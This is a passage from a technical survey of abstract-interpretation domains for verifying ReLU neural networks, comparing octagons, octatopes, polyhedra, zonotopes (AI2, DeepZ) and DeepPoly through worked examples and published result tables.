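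The formulas give the tightest octagon only if the inputs form a box, which they do in the first layer but usually not in later ones. For x7, the inputs x5 and x6 also satisfy x5 + x6 ≤ 2. The formulas don't use this constraint, so they give x7 ≤ 4. Closure then combines the formulas' other constraints with x5 + x6 ≤ 2 and lowers the bound to 3, as with the rule that needs less computation.

Better affine rules also don't solve the problem with the ReLU, whose bent graph no convex domain can represent exactly. Goubault and colleagues address this by using tropical arithmetic, in which the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. The function max(0, x) is linear in this arithmetic, so its graph can be represented exactly by a tropical polyhedron, the solution set of a system of tropical linear inequalities. In ordinary terms, such a set is a particular kind of union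 of zones and need not be convex. However, ordinary affine maps are not linear in tropical arithmetic, so tropical polyhedra have to approximate the affine steps that ordinary polyhedra represent exactly.

Their example network has a neuron y1 = max(0, x1 − x2 − 1), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The goal is to prove that y1 never exceeds 0.5 when x1 is between −0.25 and 0.25. This is true because y1 is at most 0.25 there. But y1 can be 0 when x1 is −1 and 1 when x1 is 1, so a convex set that covers the whole range of x1 must contain the line segment between these two points. At x1 = 0.25, y1 is 0.625 on this segment, so no convex description of the whole input square can prove the property. The tropical polyhedron is exact here and proves it.

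This is a limitation of convex domains, but it is easy to avoid in this example. If the analyser starts from the smaller range for x1, interval arithmetic alone gives y1 ≤ 0.25.

The approximate affine steps also reduce precision. For the two outputs of the same network, the tropical polyhedron has 2.5 times the area of the exact set. Splitting the range of x1 in two reduces this to 1.5 times, and splitting it further reduces it to 1.25 times. Splitting works with one or two inputs, but doing it for every pixel in an image would produce far too many pieces. Goubault and colleagues describe their evaluation, which used a prototype, as preliminary.

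### Octatopes: an octagon behind an affine map

Another repair keeps the octagon but moves it. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, describe a set of values as

{ G·z + c : z lies in an octagon }.

The matrix G and the vector c turn z, a list of auxiliary variables, into neuron values. The set of these values is an octatope if z ranges over an octagon, or a hexatope if z ranges over a zone.

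An affine layer with weights W and biases d replaces G by W·G and c by W·c + d and leaves the octagon unchanged, so the step is exact for any weights. In the example with a = 2x, take z = x. The variables a and c are then 2·z and 2·z − 2·z = 0, so no precision is lost.

The difficulty comes back at the ReLU, where the analyser has to cut the set along a plane to separate a neuron's positive inputs from its negative ones. Expressed in z, this cut is an inequality with arbitrary coefficients, which an octagon cannot represent. Bak and colleagues replace the cut set with the smallest octagon around it, a step they call domain contraction, and may have to solve a linear program for every constraint of that octagon. An octatope therefore handles affine steps exactly but needs a computationally heavy approximation whenever a ReLU splits the set.

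They tested this on the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified with Reluplex. The main analysis was exact. It followed every path through the ReLUs separately, and used a linear program to find out whether a neuron was unstable on the current path. The octatope served as a prefilter: if it already showed that a neuron's input could not change sign, the analysis could skip the linear program. For comparison they also used zonotopes, which are affine images of a box. These are the counts for one property on one network:

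| Prefilter | Linear programs to bound neurons | Linear programs for contraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope without contraction | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope with contraction | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

The octatope was the most precise prefilter. It came fairly close to leaving only 1,886 linear programs for bounding neurons, the number a perfect prefilter would have left, because that many inputs really could take both signs. But contraction required far more linear programs than the prefilter saved. In all seven cases Bak and colleagues report, the octatope's total was higher than with no prefilter, and the zonotope without contraction had the lowest total.

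They had also hoped to gain speed from specialised algorithms for minimum-cost flow, the problem of finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network of routes. Maximising a linear function over an octagon reduces to this problem. In a test on one neural network, a flow solver from a Python library took 1.9 milliseconds per problem, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 0.17 milliseconds on the same problems written as linear programs. The flow solver also failed on 0.65% of them. These results may reflect the maturity of the software more than the merits of the two methods. In the 2023 conference version of *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks*, Bak, Dohmen and colleagues conclude that both contraction and the flow solvers have to improve before an overall speedup is possible.

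### Polyhedra as faces and as corners

Convex polyhedra represent every affine step exactly, so they avoid the octagon's problem with weights. Whether they are practical depends on how much computation the other steps take.

An analyser can store a polyhedron as a list of inequalities, which describe its faces, or as a list of its corners, called vertices (an unbounded polyhedron also needs the directions in which it extends forever). To intersect two polyhedra, the analyser combines their inequalities into one list. To join them, it combines their vertices, because the smallest convex set that contains both, their convex hull, has no other vertices. Most polyhedra analysers therefore keep both lists and convert one into the other when needed.

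The small network shows how this works for a ReLU. The input square has four vertices. For x5 = max(0, x3), the analyser cuts the square along the line x1 + x2 = 0, sets x5 to x3 on one side and to 0 on the other, and pools the vertices. Written as (x1, x2, x5), they are (1, 1, 2), (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). These are the corners of a tetrahedron with the four faces

x5 ≥ 0, x5 ≥ x1 + x2, x5 ≤ x1 + 1, x5 ≤ x2 + 1.

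Together, the two upper bounds are tighter than the best linear upper bound in terms of x3 alone, x5 ≤ ½·x3 + 1, which is their average. For the input (1, −1), the average gives only x5 ≤ 1, while x5 ≤ x2 + 1 gives the correct value, 0.

The ReLUs on x4 and x8 are also unstable, and they raise the number of vertices to five and then to six. The margin is 1 or 3 at each of the six vertices, so the polyhedron gives the margin's exact range, [1, 3]. The bounds for x7 and x11 are also exact. On this network, polyhedra match the best octagon rules and are more precise than DeepPoly, and handling six vertices takes little computation.

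With an image as input, the polyhedron already has too many vertices for any computer to list when the analysis reaches the first ReLU. If each of 784 pixels has its own interval, the region is a box with 1,568 faces, two per pixel. It has one vertex for every way of choosing the lower or upper end of each interval, which makes 2^784 vertices, or about 10^236. A better conversion algorithm would not help, because the correct output is that long. Online decomposition avoids the list while the pixels are unrelated, but the first neuron of a fully connected layer relates them all. The tropical polyhedra of Goubault and colleagues avoid this particular problem because they can represent any zone over n variables with n + 1 tropical vertices, or 785 for the 784-pixel box.

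### Why eliminating variables multiplies inequalities

An analyser can also work with inequalities alone, without listing vertices. Miné describes using linear programming to test inclusion and remove redundant inequalities, and Fourier–Motzkin elimination to compute the join.

This procedure removes a variable from a system of inequalities while keeping everything the system implies about the others. It pairs each inequality that bounds the variable from below with each one that bounds it from above, and adds them so that the variable cancels. With ten lower and ten upper bounds, 20 inequalities become 100. If half of these bound the next variable from below and half from above, eliminating it produces 50 × 50 = 2,500 inequalities, and a third elimination with the same even split produces more than 1.5 million. Many of the new inequalities are usually redundant, but the analyser has to solve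 a linear program for each one to check.

The join needs many such eliminations. A point lies in the convex hull of two polyhedra if it is a weighted average of a point from each, so the analyser adds both points and their weights as extra variables and then eliminates them. It can get one point from the other by subtraction, but it must still eliminate a full copy of all the variables. For an image with 784 pixels, that means more than 780 eliminations for a single unstable neuron.

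In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues count the same effect in a simpler setting. Substituting the two lower bounds of each ReLU, 0 and x3 for x5 and 0 and x4 for x6, into x7 = x5 + x6 gives four lower bounds for x7:

x7 ≥ 0, x7 ≥ x3, x7 ≥ x4, x7 ≥ x3 + x4.

If a neuron has p positive weights on inputs that each have two lower bounds, it has 2^p possible lower bounds after one affine step. Negative weights multiply the upper bounds in the same way, since the largest value of −x5 depends on the smallest value of x5. A neuron with 50 positive weights on unstable inputs would have about 10^15 lower bounds, and the next layer would multiply them again. Stable neurons add nothing to the count, because a single equation describes each one exactly. DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound per neuron to avoid this growth.

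In the small network, an analyser could not delete any of the four bounds as redundant, because each is the tightest for some combination of signs. When x3 and x4 are both positive, for example, only x7 ≥ x3 + x4 gives the exact value. The same holds for p unstable inputs if all 2^p combinations of signs can occur. With few input pixels, most combinations cannot occur. In a network with two inputs, 50 neurons in the first layer divide the input square along 50 straight lines into at most 1,276 pieces, so at most 1,276 of the 2^50 combinations can occur. Singh and colleagues' figure is an upper limit, and a network with hundreds of inputs can come much closer to it than one with two.

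The growth also depends on eliminating x5 and x6. An analyser could keep them as variables and store the equation x7 = x5 + x6 along with a few inequalities for each ReLU. The list would then grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, although it would describe a polyhedron with a vast number of vertices. But to find the range of each neuron whose sign it needs, the analyser would have to solve two linear programs involving all the neurons before it. This takes polynomial time but is slow for a large network. The exponential growth comes from computing convex hulls and rewriting the constraints in terms of fewer variables, not from general linear inequalities themselves.

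### Worst cases and actual networks

A full closure of an octagon with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm always takes (2n)³ steps, so the number of steps for a given network can be calculated in advance. Polyhedra are less predictable. Some provably have exponentially more vertices than faces, or the reverse, while others, such as the tetrahedron above, have equal numbers of each. Whether an analysis encounters the exponential case depends on the program or network. Miné notes that polyhedra have shown exponential complexity in practice, but he is referring to the analysis of ordinary programs.

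Singh and colleagues write that using the full expressive power of polyhedra to analyze a network with thousands of neurons is practically infeasible because of the exponential number of constraints. They give no running times to support this. The argument is very strong for image classifiers, since the input box alone has too many vertices for any method that lists them.

The case against general polyhedra is much weaker for networks with few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five, and a box over five inputs has ten faces and only 32 vertices. The exact analysis that Bak and colleagues tried to speed up works with general polyhedra. It uses linear star sets, which have the same form as octatopes except that z may satisfy any linear inequalities. Star sets handle affine layers exactly, and they also handle the cuts at a ReLU exactly, because they can store each cut as one more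 inequality. The analysis never computes a convex hull, since it follows the two sides of each cut separately. Without any prefilter, it finished all seven cases in the experiments, using between 38,748 and 91,762 linear programs for each.

Bak and colleagues chose these cases because earlier work had shown that exact analysis was feasible on them, so we cannot infer from the results how it would do on harder cases. The results do show that polyhedra can handle real networks with 300 ReLUs if there are few inputs and the analyser splits instead of joining.

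## Zonotopes: keeping a classical domain and rewriting its ReLU rule

Program analysers used zonotopes, which are affine images of a box, for years before anyone applied them to neural networks. Zonotopes represent affine layers exactly, whatever the weights, without vertex lists or linear programs. AI2, the first network analyser to offer them, lost much of this advantage by treating each ReLU like any other if-statement. Its successor, DeepZ, kept zonotopes but replaced the ReLU rule.

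### Affine forms and noise symbols

A zonotope analyser describes every variable by an affine form, a constant plus multiples of noise symbols:

x = c + a₁·ε₁ + a₂·ε₂ + … + aₙ·εₙ.

Each noise symbol ε can take any value in [−1, 1], so x ranges over c plus or minus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. An input in [0.2, 0.6] becomes 0.4 + 0.2·ε. In the small network, x1 is ε₁ and x2 is ε₂.

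The domain is relational because variables can share symbols. The first affine layer gives x3 = ε₁ + ε₂ and x4 = ε₁ − ε₂, so their sum is 2·ε₁, which is at most 2. Intervals would allow 4. As with an octatope, affine layers are exact, because they multiply the coefficients and constants by the weights and add the biases. The input representation also stays small, since a box over 784 pixels needs only 784 symbols.

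Affine forms of this kind came into static analysis through numerical software. The industrial analyser Fluctuat uses an early version of the domain to study floating-point programs (Goubault and Putot, 2009, *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*). It keeps one affine form for the value a variable would have in exact arithmetic and another for its rounding error, with a separate noise symbol for the rounding error introduced at each point of the program (Goubault and Putot, *Static analysis of finite precision computations*). An engineer can then trace an inaccurate result to the lines that cause it. The aircraft industry uses Fluctuat on the C libraries of control programs (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*).

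In *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot compared zonotopes with the other classical domains on code that has something in common with a network. One of their programs approximates the square root of a number between 16 and 20 by repeating a formula with several multiplications. They wrote out five rounds of the loop, so the analysers only had to handle straight-line code. The true square roots lie between 4 and 4.47.

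| Domain | Range found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.51, 8.44] | 0.0001 s |
| Octagons | [0.51, 7.91] | 0.01 s |
| Polyhedra | [2.22, 6.56] | 310 s |
| Zonotopes | [3.97, 4.51] | 0.001 s |

The polyhedra result is surprising because every zonotope is a polyhedron, so polyhedra, the more expressive domain, should be at least as precise. The shapes cannot explain the loss of precision, so it must come from the domain's rules for operations (its transformers), most likely the one for multiplication. A domain's transformers limit its precision, and this also turned out to be true of zonotopes on neural networks.

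### AI2: ReLU as an ordinary conditional

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation to networks of realistic size. The paper mentions one earlier abstraction-based method, from 2010, that had succeeded on a network with six neurons. AI2 rewrites a network as affine maps and case distinctions, and passes them to Apron, a standard library of numerical domains. The user can choose intervals, zonotopes or polyhedra, or a set of up to N such shapes, which postpones some joins. When a set exceeds N shapes, AI2 merges two whose bounding boxes have nearby centres.

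AI2 handles each ReLU like an if-statement, cutting the abstract element into cases and joining the results. Max pooling works the same way, with one case for each neuron that might be the largest. The advantage of this design is that any domain with an affine rule, an intersection and a join can be used, and soundness follows directly.

Zonotopes handle both of these operations poorly. Cutting a zonotope along a plane rarely leaves a zonotope, and Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, call such tests a known drawback of the method. One remedy, which Gehr and colleagues use in their example, is to narrow the ranges of the noise symbols. But for the ReLU on x3 = ε₁ + ε₂, the condition x3 ≥ 0 narrows neither symbol, because ε₁ can still be −1 if ε₂ is 1, and vice versa. The cut leaves the affine form unchanged.

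The join loses more precision. For each noise symbol, the formula in Taylor1+, Apron's zonotope domain, keeps the value closest to zero in the range between the two branches' coefficients. In the positive branch x5 is ε₁ + ε₂, and in the other it is 0, so both coefficients become 0. This leaves x5 as a constant plus one new symbol, with no connection to the pixels. Its range is at best [0, 2], which intervals also find. In the example that Gehr and colleagues work through, the join loses nothing because one of the two zonotopes lies inside the other.

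Even so, zonotopes did much better than intervals in AI2's tests. The property was robustness to brightening: every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ could take any value between its own and full white, independently of the others. With ten images and six values of δ, there were 60 properties per dataset. The largest fully connected networks had nine layers of 200 neurons:

| Dataset | Proved with intervals | Proved with zonotopes |
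|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 25 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

A proof with zonotopes took less than ten seconds on average on the MNIST versions of these networks. Sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved more MNIST properties than a single zonotope at all four values of δ where the single zonotope had missed some. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons each, these sets proved 57 of the 60 properties, while Reluplex proved three with a limit of one hour per property. AI2 also analysed convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, which Reluplex did not support.

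Brightening is a fairly easy test, though. In one image of an 8, only 84 of the 784 pixels could change at the largest δ, so the region had far fewer dimensions than if every pixel could vary.

Gehr and colleagues also tried polyhedra, but left them out of their results because the analysis took several days even on their smallest networks, which had three layers of 20 neurons. The collision-avoidance networks that Bak and colleagues analysed exactly with star sets had five times as many neurons. But those networks had only five inputs, while AI2's had hundreds or thousands. AI2 also joins the branches at every unstable ReLU, whereas the star-set analysis follows them separately.

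### A ReLU rule made for zonotopes

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepZ later the same year in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They criticise AI2's ReLU rule as slow and imprecise, and replace its cut and join with a single formula for unstable neurons, those whose input x ranges over [l, u] with l below zero and u above it. For other neurons, the output y gets the same affine form as x if x cannot be negative, and is 0 if x cannot be positive.

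The idea is to write y as λ·x plus a small uncertain amount, so that y keeps the noise symbols of x. For a slope λ between 0 and 1, that amount has to cover the gap

max(0, x) − λ·x.

When x is negative, the gap is −λ·x, which falls from −λ·l at the left end to 0 at x = 0. When x is positive, it is (1 − λ)·x, which rises from 0 to (1 − λ)·u at the right end. The gap is therefore never negative and never exceeds the larger of the two end values. A steeper slope increases the left one and decreases the right one, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal. Setting −λ·l = (1 − λ)·u gives λ = u/(u − l), and the largest gap is then −u·l/(u − l). If μ is half of this, every amount between 0 and 2μ has the form μ + μ·ε, with ε a new noise symbol. The rule is

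y = λ·x + μ + μ·ε, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

The rule is sound. For any x in [l, u], the gap lies between 0 and 2μ, so some ε in [−1, 1] makes the right-hand side equal to max(0, x). No other variable uses the new symbol yet, so it can take that value whatever values the other symbols have. The zonotope therefore still contains every combination of values that can occur.

In the plane of x and y, the formula describes a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. Singh and colleagues derive the same λ by minimising the parallelogram's area. Minimising the volume of the whole zonotope instead would take too much computation and could not be done neuron by neuron. For sigmoid and tanh, they set λ to the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends of the input range.

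The time to analyse one ReLU grows linearly with the number of noise symbols. Each unstable neuron adds a symbol, so the analysis slows down as the input region grows and more neurons become unstable. DeepZ stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds its ends outwards, so the proof still holds when the analyser computes in floating point.

A zonotope's precision in later operations depends on which symbols it keeps, as well as on its area. Goubault and Putot give the example of a function that returns x + 1 if x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise, for x in [−1, 1]. With x = ε₁, one sound description of the result is ε₁ + η, where η is a new symbol. Subtracting x leaves η, which gives the tightest possible interval, [−1, 1]. Another zonotope has a smaller area but describes the result only through new symbols, so the same subtraction gives [−3, 3]. DeepZ's rule keeps the old symbols,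 multiplied by λ, whereas the join in the x3 example discarded them.

### DeepZ's results, and the same bounds from Fast-Lin

Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, where every pixel could change by up to ε. AI2 was significantly slower and proved significantly fewer properties. Some of the difference in speed may come from the implementation, since DeepZ's transformers are written in C for the ELINA library. The difference in precision almost certainly comes from the treatment of the ReLU, since both analysers used zonotopes and handled affine layers exactly, up to rounding.

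DeepZ's results on large networks were a milestone at the time. The team took the first 100 test images of each dataset:

| Network | Hidden units | ε | Verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, with skip connection | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
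| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

On the network with 88,500 hidden units, where a single octagon closure would take days, DeepZ needed a little over two minutes per image.

These percentages depend heavily on how the networks were trained. All the networks were trained with DiffAI, which runs an abstract interpretation with its own zonotope rules during training and rewards the network for being provable. It would be wrong to expect 97% on an ordinary network of the same size. The CIFAR-10 result is also for a very small region, in which each colour value may change by up to about 1.5 steps out of 255.

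Fast-Lin, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), matches DeepZ's precision without using zonotopes. It computes linear bounds on each neuron layer by layer, and each layer takes about as much work as the matrix products of an ordinary evaluation. On the network with 610 hidden units, Fast-Lin verified the same share of properties as DeepZ, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) states that the two methods use the same relaxation and give numerically identical bounds.

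The reason is visible in the formula. If ε ranges over [−1, 1], DeepZ's rule amounts to

λ·x ≤ y ≤ λ·x + 2μ,

which are two parallel lines, and Fast-Lin uses the same two. Suppose a later expression contains y with coefficient w. Fast-Lin gets a lower bound by taking the lower line if w is positive and the upper line if w is negative. DeepZ gets it by setting ε to −1 or to 1 in the same two cases. Both are left with w·λ·x plus the same constant.

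Much of the early progress came from a better ReLU rule, without a change of domain. Zonotopes, like octagons, were designed for ordinary numerical programs, so the objection that Singh and colleagues later raised against polyhedra and octagons does not apply to every older domain. DeepZ did have features that Fast-Lin lacked, including support for convolutional layers and smooth activation functions, and soundness under floating-point arithmetic. The analyser *ERAN* still offers DeepZ alongside DeepPoly, as well as a version of DeepZ that adds exact solvers for more precision.

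### The small network, and the price of symmetry

Both x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 2], so the rule gives λ = ½ and μ = ½ for the first two ReLUs. The rest of the analysis is addition, except for the ReLUs applied to x7 and x8. The range of x7 is [−1, 3], which gives λ = ¾ and μ = ⅜. The range of x8 is [−2, 2], so λ and μ are again ½.

| Variable | Affine form | Range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0.5 + 0.5·ε₁ + 0.5·ε₂ + 0.5·ε₃ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
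| x6 | 0.5 + 0.5·ε₁ − 0.5·ε₂ + 0.5·ε₄ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | 1 + ε₁ + 0.5·ε₃ + 0.5·ε₄ | [−1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | ε₂ + 0.5·ε₃ − 0.5·ε₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | 1.125 + 0.75·ε₁ + 0.375·(ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅) | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x10, x12 | 0.5 + 0.5·ε₂ + 0.25·ε₃ − 0.25·ε₄ + 0.5·ε₆ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [−0.25, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| margin | 2.125 + 0.75·ε₁ + 0.375·(ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅) | [0.25, 4] | [1, 3] |

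The margin is at least 0.25, so the network is robust on the whole square. The proof depends on shared symbols. The forms of x11 and x12 both contain x10, which cancels when the analyser subtracts one form from the other. Subtracting the two ranges instead would give a lower bound of −2.25.

The zonotope's upper bounds on x7, x11 and the margin are tighter than those of intervals, but several of its lower bounds are worse. For example, it allows x5 to be −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This happens because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre (flipping the sign of every noise symbol gives the opposite point), while the graph of a ReLU is not. The smallest convex set containing that graph is a triangle with area −u·l/2, and the parallelogram in DeepZ has twice that area.

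The error then spreads to x7. Since x5 and x6 are never negative, x7 is never negative either, and interval analysis easily shows this. But the zonotope puts x7 in [−1, 3], so the analyser treats a stable neuron as unstable and adds an unnecessary symbol.

Correcting only that mistake makes the result worse. Suppose the analyser also runs an interval analysis, which gives x7 a lower bound of 0. It then copies the affine form of x7 to x9, and the margin becomes 2 + ε₁ + 0.5·ε₃ + 0.5·ε₄, with a range of [0, 4]. The proof fails because the lower bound is not positive. The earlier proof happened to succeed because the rule for unstable neurons multiplied the impossible value −1 by ¾. To complete the proof, an analyser that uses the interval bounds would also have to use x9 ≥ 0 at the end.

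On this network too, a parallelogram with a larger area can give a better bound. With λ = 0, the parallelogram for x3 is a box with twice the smallest area, and x5 becomes 1 + ε₃. If the analyser uses λ = 0 for every unstable neuron, x7 lies in [0, 4] and the margin in [1, 5]. The lower bound of the margin is exact because its proof requires only that x9 is not negative. On a deep network, the same choice would lose the relation between every unstable neuron and the inputs, and the result would be close to that of the interval analysis that proved 11 of 60 properties in AI2's tests.

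Combining the flat lower bound, x5 ≥ 0, with the sloping upper bound, x5 ≤ ½·x3 + 1, would help. But Singh and colleagues point out in the DeepPoly paper that the zonotope domain of AI2 and DeepZ cannot express this shape, whose two bounding lines are not parallel.

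## How DeepPoly describes a layer

DeepPoly stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for every neuron and chooses their slopes separately, so the bounding lines need not be parallel. The resulting shape is a restricted kind of convex polyhedron whose number of inequalities grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

### Two linear bounds and an interval per neuron

Take the variables x1 to xn in the order in which the program computes them. For each variable x_i, a DeepPoly element contains

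L_i ≤ x_i ≤ U_i and l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i.

L_i and U_i are linear expressions, each a constant plus a weighted sum of variables with numbers below i. The ends of the interval, l_i and u_i, are plain numbers. A network with n variables therefore has 2n linear inequalities and n intervals. For the small network that makes 24 inequalities, compared with 288 bounds in an octagon, although a single DeepPoly inequality can have as many coefficients as there are earlier variables. This is the complete element for the small network, from the 2019 paper by Singh and colleagues:

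| Variable | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | 0 | ½·x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | ½·x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | [0, 3] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | x7 | x7 | [0, 3] |
| x10 | 0 | ½·x8 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 5.5] |
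| x12 | x10 | x10 | [0, 2] |

No variables come before the inputs, so the inputs' linear bounds are constants. For the affine steps, DeepPoly computes the intervals from the linear bounds by back-substitution, which replaces each earlier neuron in a bound with that neuron's own linear bound until only the inputs remain.

### Why the intervals must cover the linear bounds

In the 2019 definition, the linear inequalities alone determine which set an element a describes:

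γ(a) = { x : L_i(x) ≤ x_i ≤ U_i(x) for every i }.

The intervals only summarise the set of values that the linear bounds allow. Every transformer has to preserve the invariant that each variable's interval contains all the values those bounds allow for it.

The ReLU rule shows why the invariant is needed. The rule uses the interval [−2, 2] of x3 to draw the line ½·x3 + 1 above the ReLU graph. Without the invariant, the linear bounds could also allow x3 = −3, where the line has the value −½ but the ReLU is 0. The new element would then leave out the pair (−3, 0). This would make the rule unsound, because soundness covers every point of the old set, even one that the network never produces.

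DeepPoly sometimes uses x5 ≥ x3 as the lower bound of a ReLU. It then has to record [−2, 2] as the interval for x5, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The linear bounds alone allow negative values, so an interval starting at 0 would break the invariant.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* later changes the definition so that an element describes the points that satisfy both the linear bounds and the intervals. The invariant then holds automatically, and the interval for x5 can start at 0 whatever the linear lower bound is.

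### Affine steps and stable neurons lose nothing

For an affine step, the transformer uses the weighted sum itself as both bounds:

L_i = U_i = v + Σ_j w_j·x_j.

DeepPoly's description of an affine step is exact for any weights. Singh and colleagues prove that the new element describes exactly the old set with each point extended by the correct value of x_i. Any loss of precision at this step comes from computing the interval.

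The rule for y = max(0, x) depends on the interval [l, u] of x:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, so both linear bounds are 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output always equals the input, so both linear bounds are x and y has the same interval as x.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and two linear bounds cannot describe its bent graph exactly.

### The triangle and its two lower bounds

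Over the interval [l, u], the graph of an unstable ReLU runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). Any convex set that contains the graph contains these three points, and therefore the triangle between them. The triangle also contains the whole graph, so it is the smallest such set. Its three sides are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* credits this relaxation to Rüdiger Ehlers (2017) and calls it optimal for a single ReLU. It is optimal only among relaxations that relate y to x alone. The tetrahedron for x5 was tighter because it used the two pixels separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives stronger relaxations for single neurons that verifiers can still propagate quickly.

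DeepPoly can store the triangle's upper bound, but it has room for only one lower bound. Singh and colleagues drop the other because keeping both could make the number of bounds grow exponentially in later layers. They use

y ≥ λ·x, with λ between 0 and 1.

The two lower sides of the triangle correspond to λ = 0 and λ = 1. The slopes in between are also valid, since a weighted average of two lower bounds is a lower bound.

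Under the later definition, an element can represent the whole triangle, with y ≥ x as the linear bound and y ≥ 0 as part of the interval. Singh and colleagues point this out in the 2025 monograph, but add that back-substitution cannot use the extra precision. It replaces y with a single linear expression, so it can use only one of the two lower bounds.

To prove that the rule is sound, let l < 0 < u, let x lie in [l, u], and let λ lie between 0 and 1.

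- If x is negative, then λ·x ≤ 0 = max(0, x). The upper line is at least 0, because x ≥ l.
- If x is 0 or positive, then λ·x ≤ x = max(0, x). The upper line minus x equals −l·(u − x)/(u − l), which cannot be negative, because l is negative and x ≤ u.

The invariant guarantees that x lies in [l, u] at every point of the old element, so the true output satisfies both new inequalities there. The inequalities for the other neurons do not change.

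### Choosing the slope by area

DeepPoly picks the lower slope that leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The region between λ·x and the upper line is a trapezoid of width u − l. Its vertical sides have length −λ·l on the left and (1 − λ)·u on the right, so its area is

½·(u − l)·(u − λ·(u + l)).

For fixed l and u, this expression is linear in λ, so the area is smallest at either λ = 0 or λ = 1. With λ = 0 the area is ½·u·(u − l), and with λ = 1 it is ½·(−l)·(u − l). DeepPoly therefore uses slope 0 if u ≤ −l and slope 1 otherwise. Roughly, a neuron whose input range is mostly negative gets y ≥ 0, and one whose range is mostly positive gets y ≥ x.

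For an input in [−3, 1], the upper line is ¼·x + ¾, and the options compare as follows:

| Description | Lower bound | Upper bound | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 and x | ¼·x + ¾ | 1.5 |
| DeepPoly (slope 0) | 0 | ¼·x + ¾ | 2 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | ¼·x | ¼·x + ¾ | 3 |
| Interval | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Slope 1 | x | ¼·x + ¾ | 6 |

DeepPoly's area is never larger than that of DeepZ's zonotope, which has the same upper line and a lower line λ·x with λ = u/(u − l). Because this λ lies between 0 and 1, the zonotope is one of the trapezoids above, and DeepPoly uses the smallest of them.

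The two areas are equal only when u = −l. DeepPoly's area gets closer to the triangle's as the interval becomes more lopsided. For [−9, 1], the areas are 4.5 for the triangle, 5 for DeepPoly and 9 for the zonotope.

### Why a smaller area can give a worse bound

For the input range [−3, 1], DeepPoly's shape is smaller than the zonotope's but does not lie entirely inside it. DeepPoly allows the pair (1, 0.1), which the zonotope excludes because its lower line is at 0.25 when the input is 1. The monograph notes that the two domains are incomparable in general, although DeepPoly is often more precise in practice.

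This can affect the final result. Suppose a later neuron computes y − ¼·x. It can get x from a neighbouring ReLU whose input, x + 3, is never negative and so passes through unchanged. The true minimum is 0. The zonotope gives this minimum exactly, because its lower bound for y is ¼·x, which cancels the −¼·x. DeepPoly replaces y with 0, leaving −¼·x, which has a minimum of −0.25 at x = 1.

The small network shows the same effect with areas that are exactly equal. Both x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 2], so u = −l and every lower slope from 0 to 1 gives an area of 4. DeepPoly uses slope 0 in such a tie, and DeepZ's formula gives ½. The last row of the table uses slope 1 for both neurons:

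| Lower slope for x5 and x6 | Area per neuron | Range of x7 | Range of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DeepPoly) | 4 | [0, 3] | [1, 4] |
| ½ (DeepZ) | 4 | [−1, 3] | [0.25, 4] |
| 1 | 4 | [−2, 3] | [−1, 4] |

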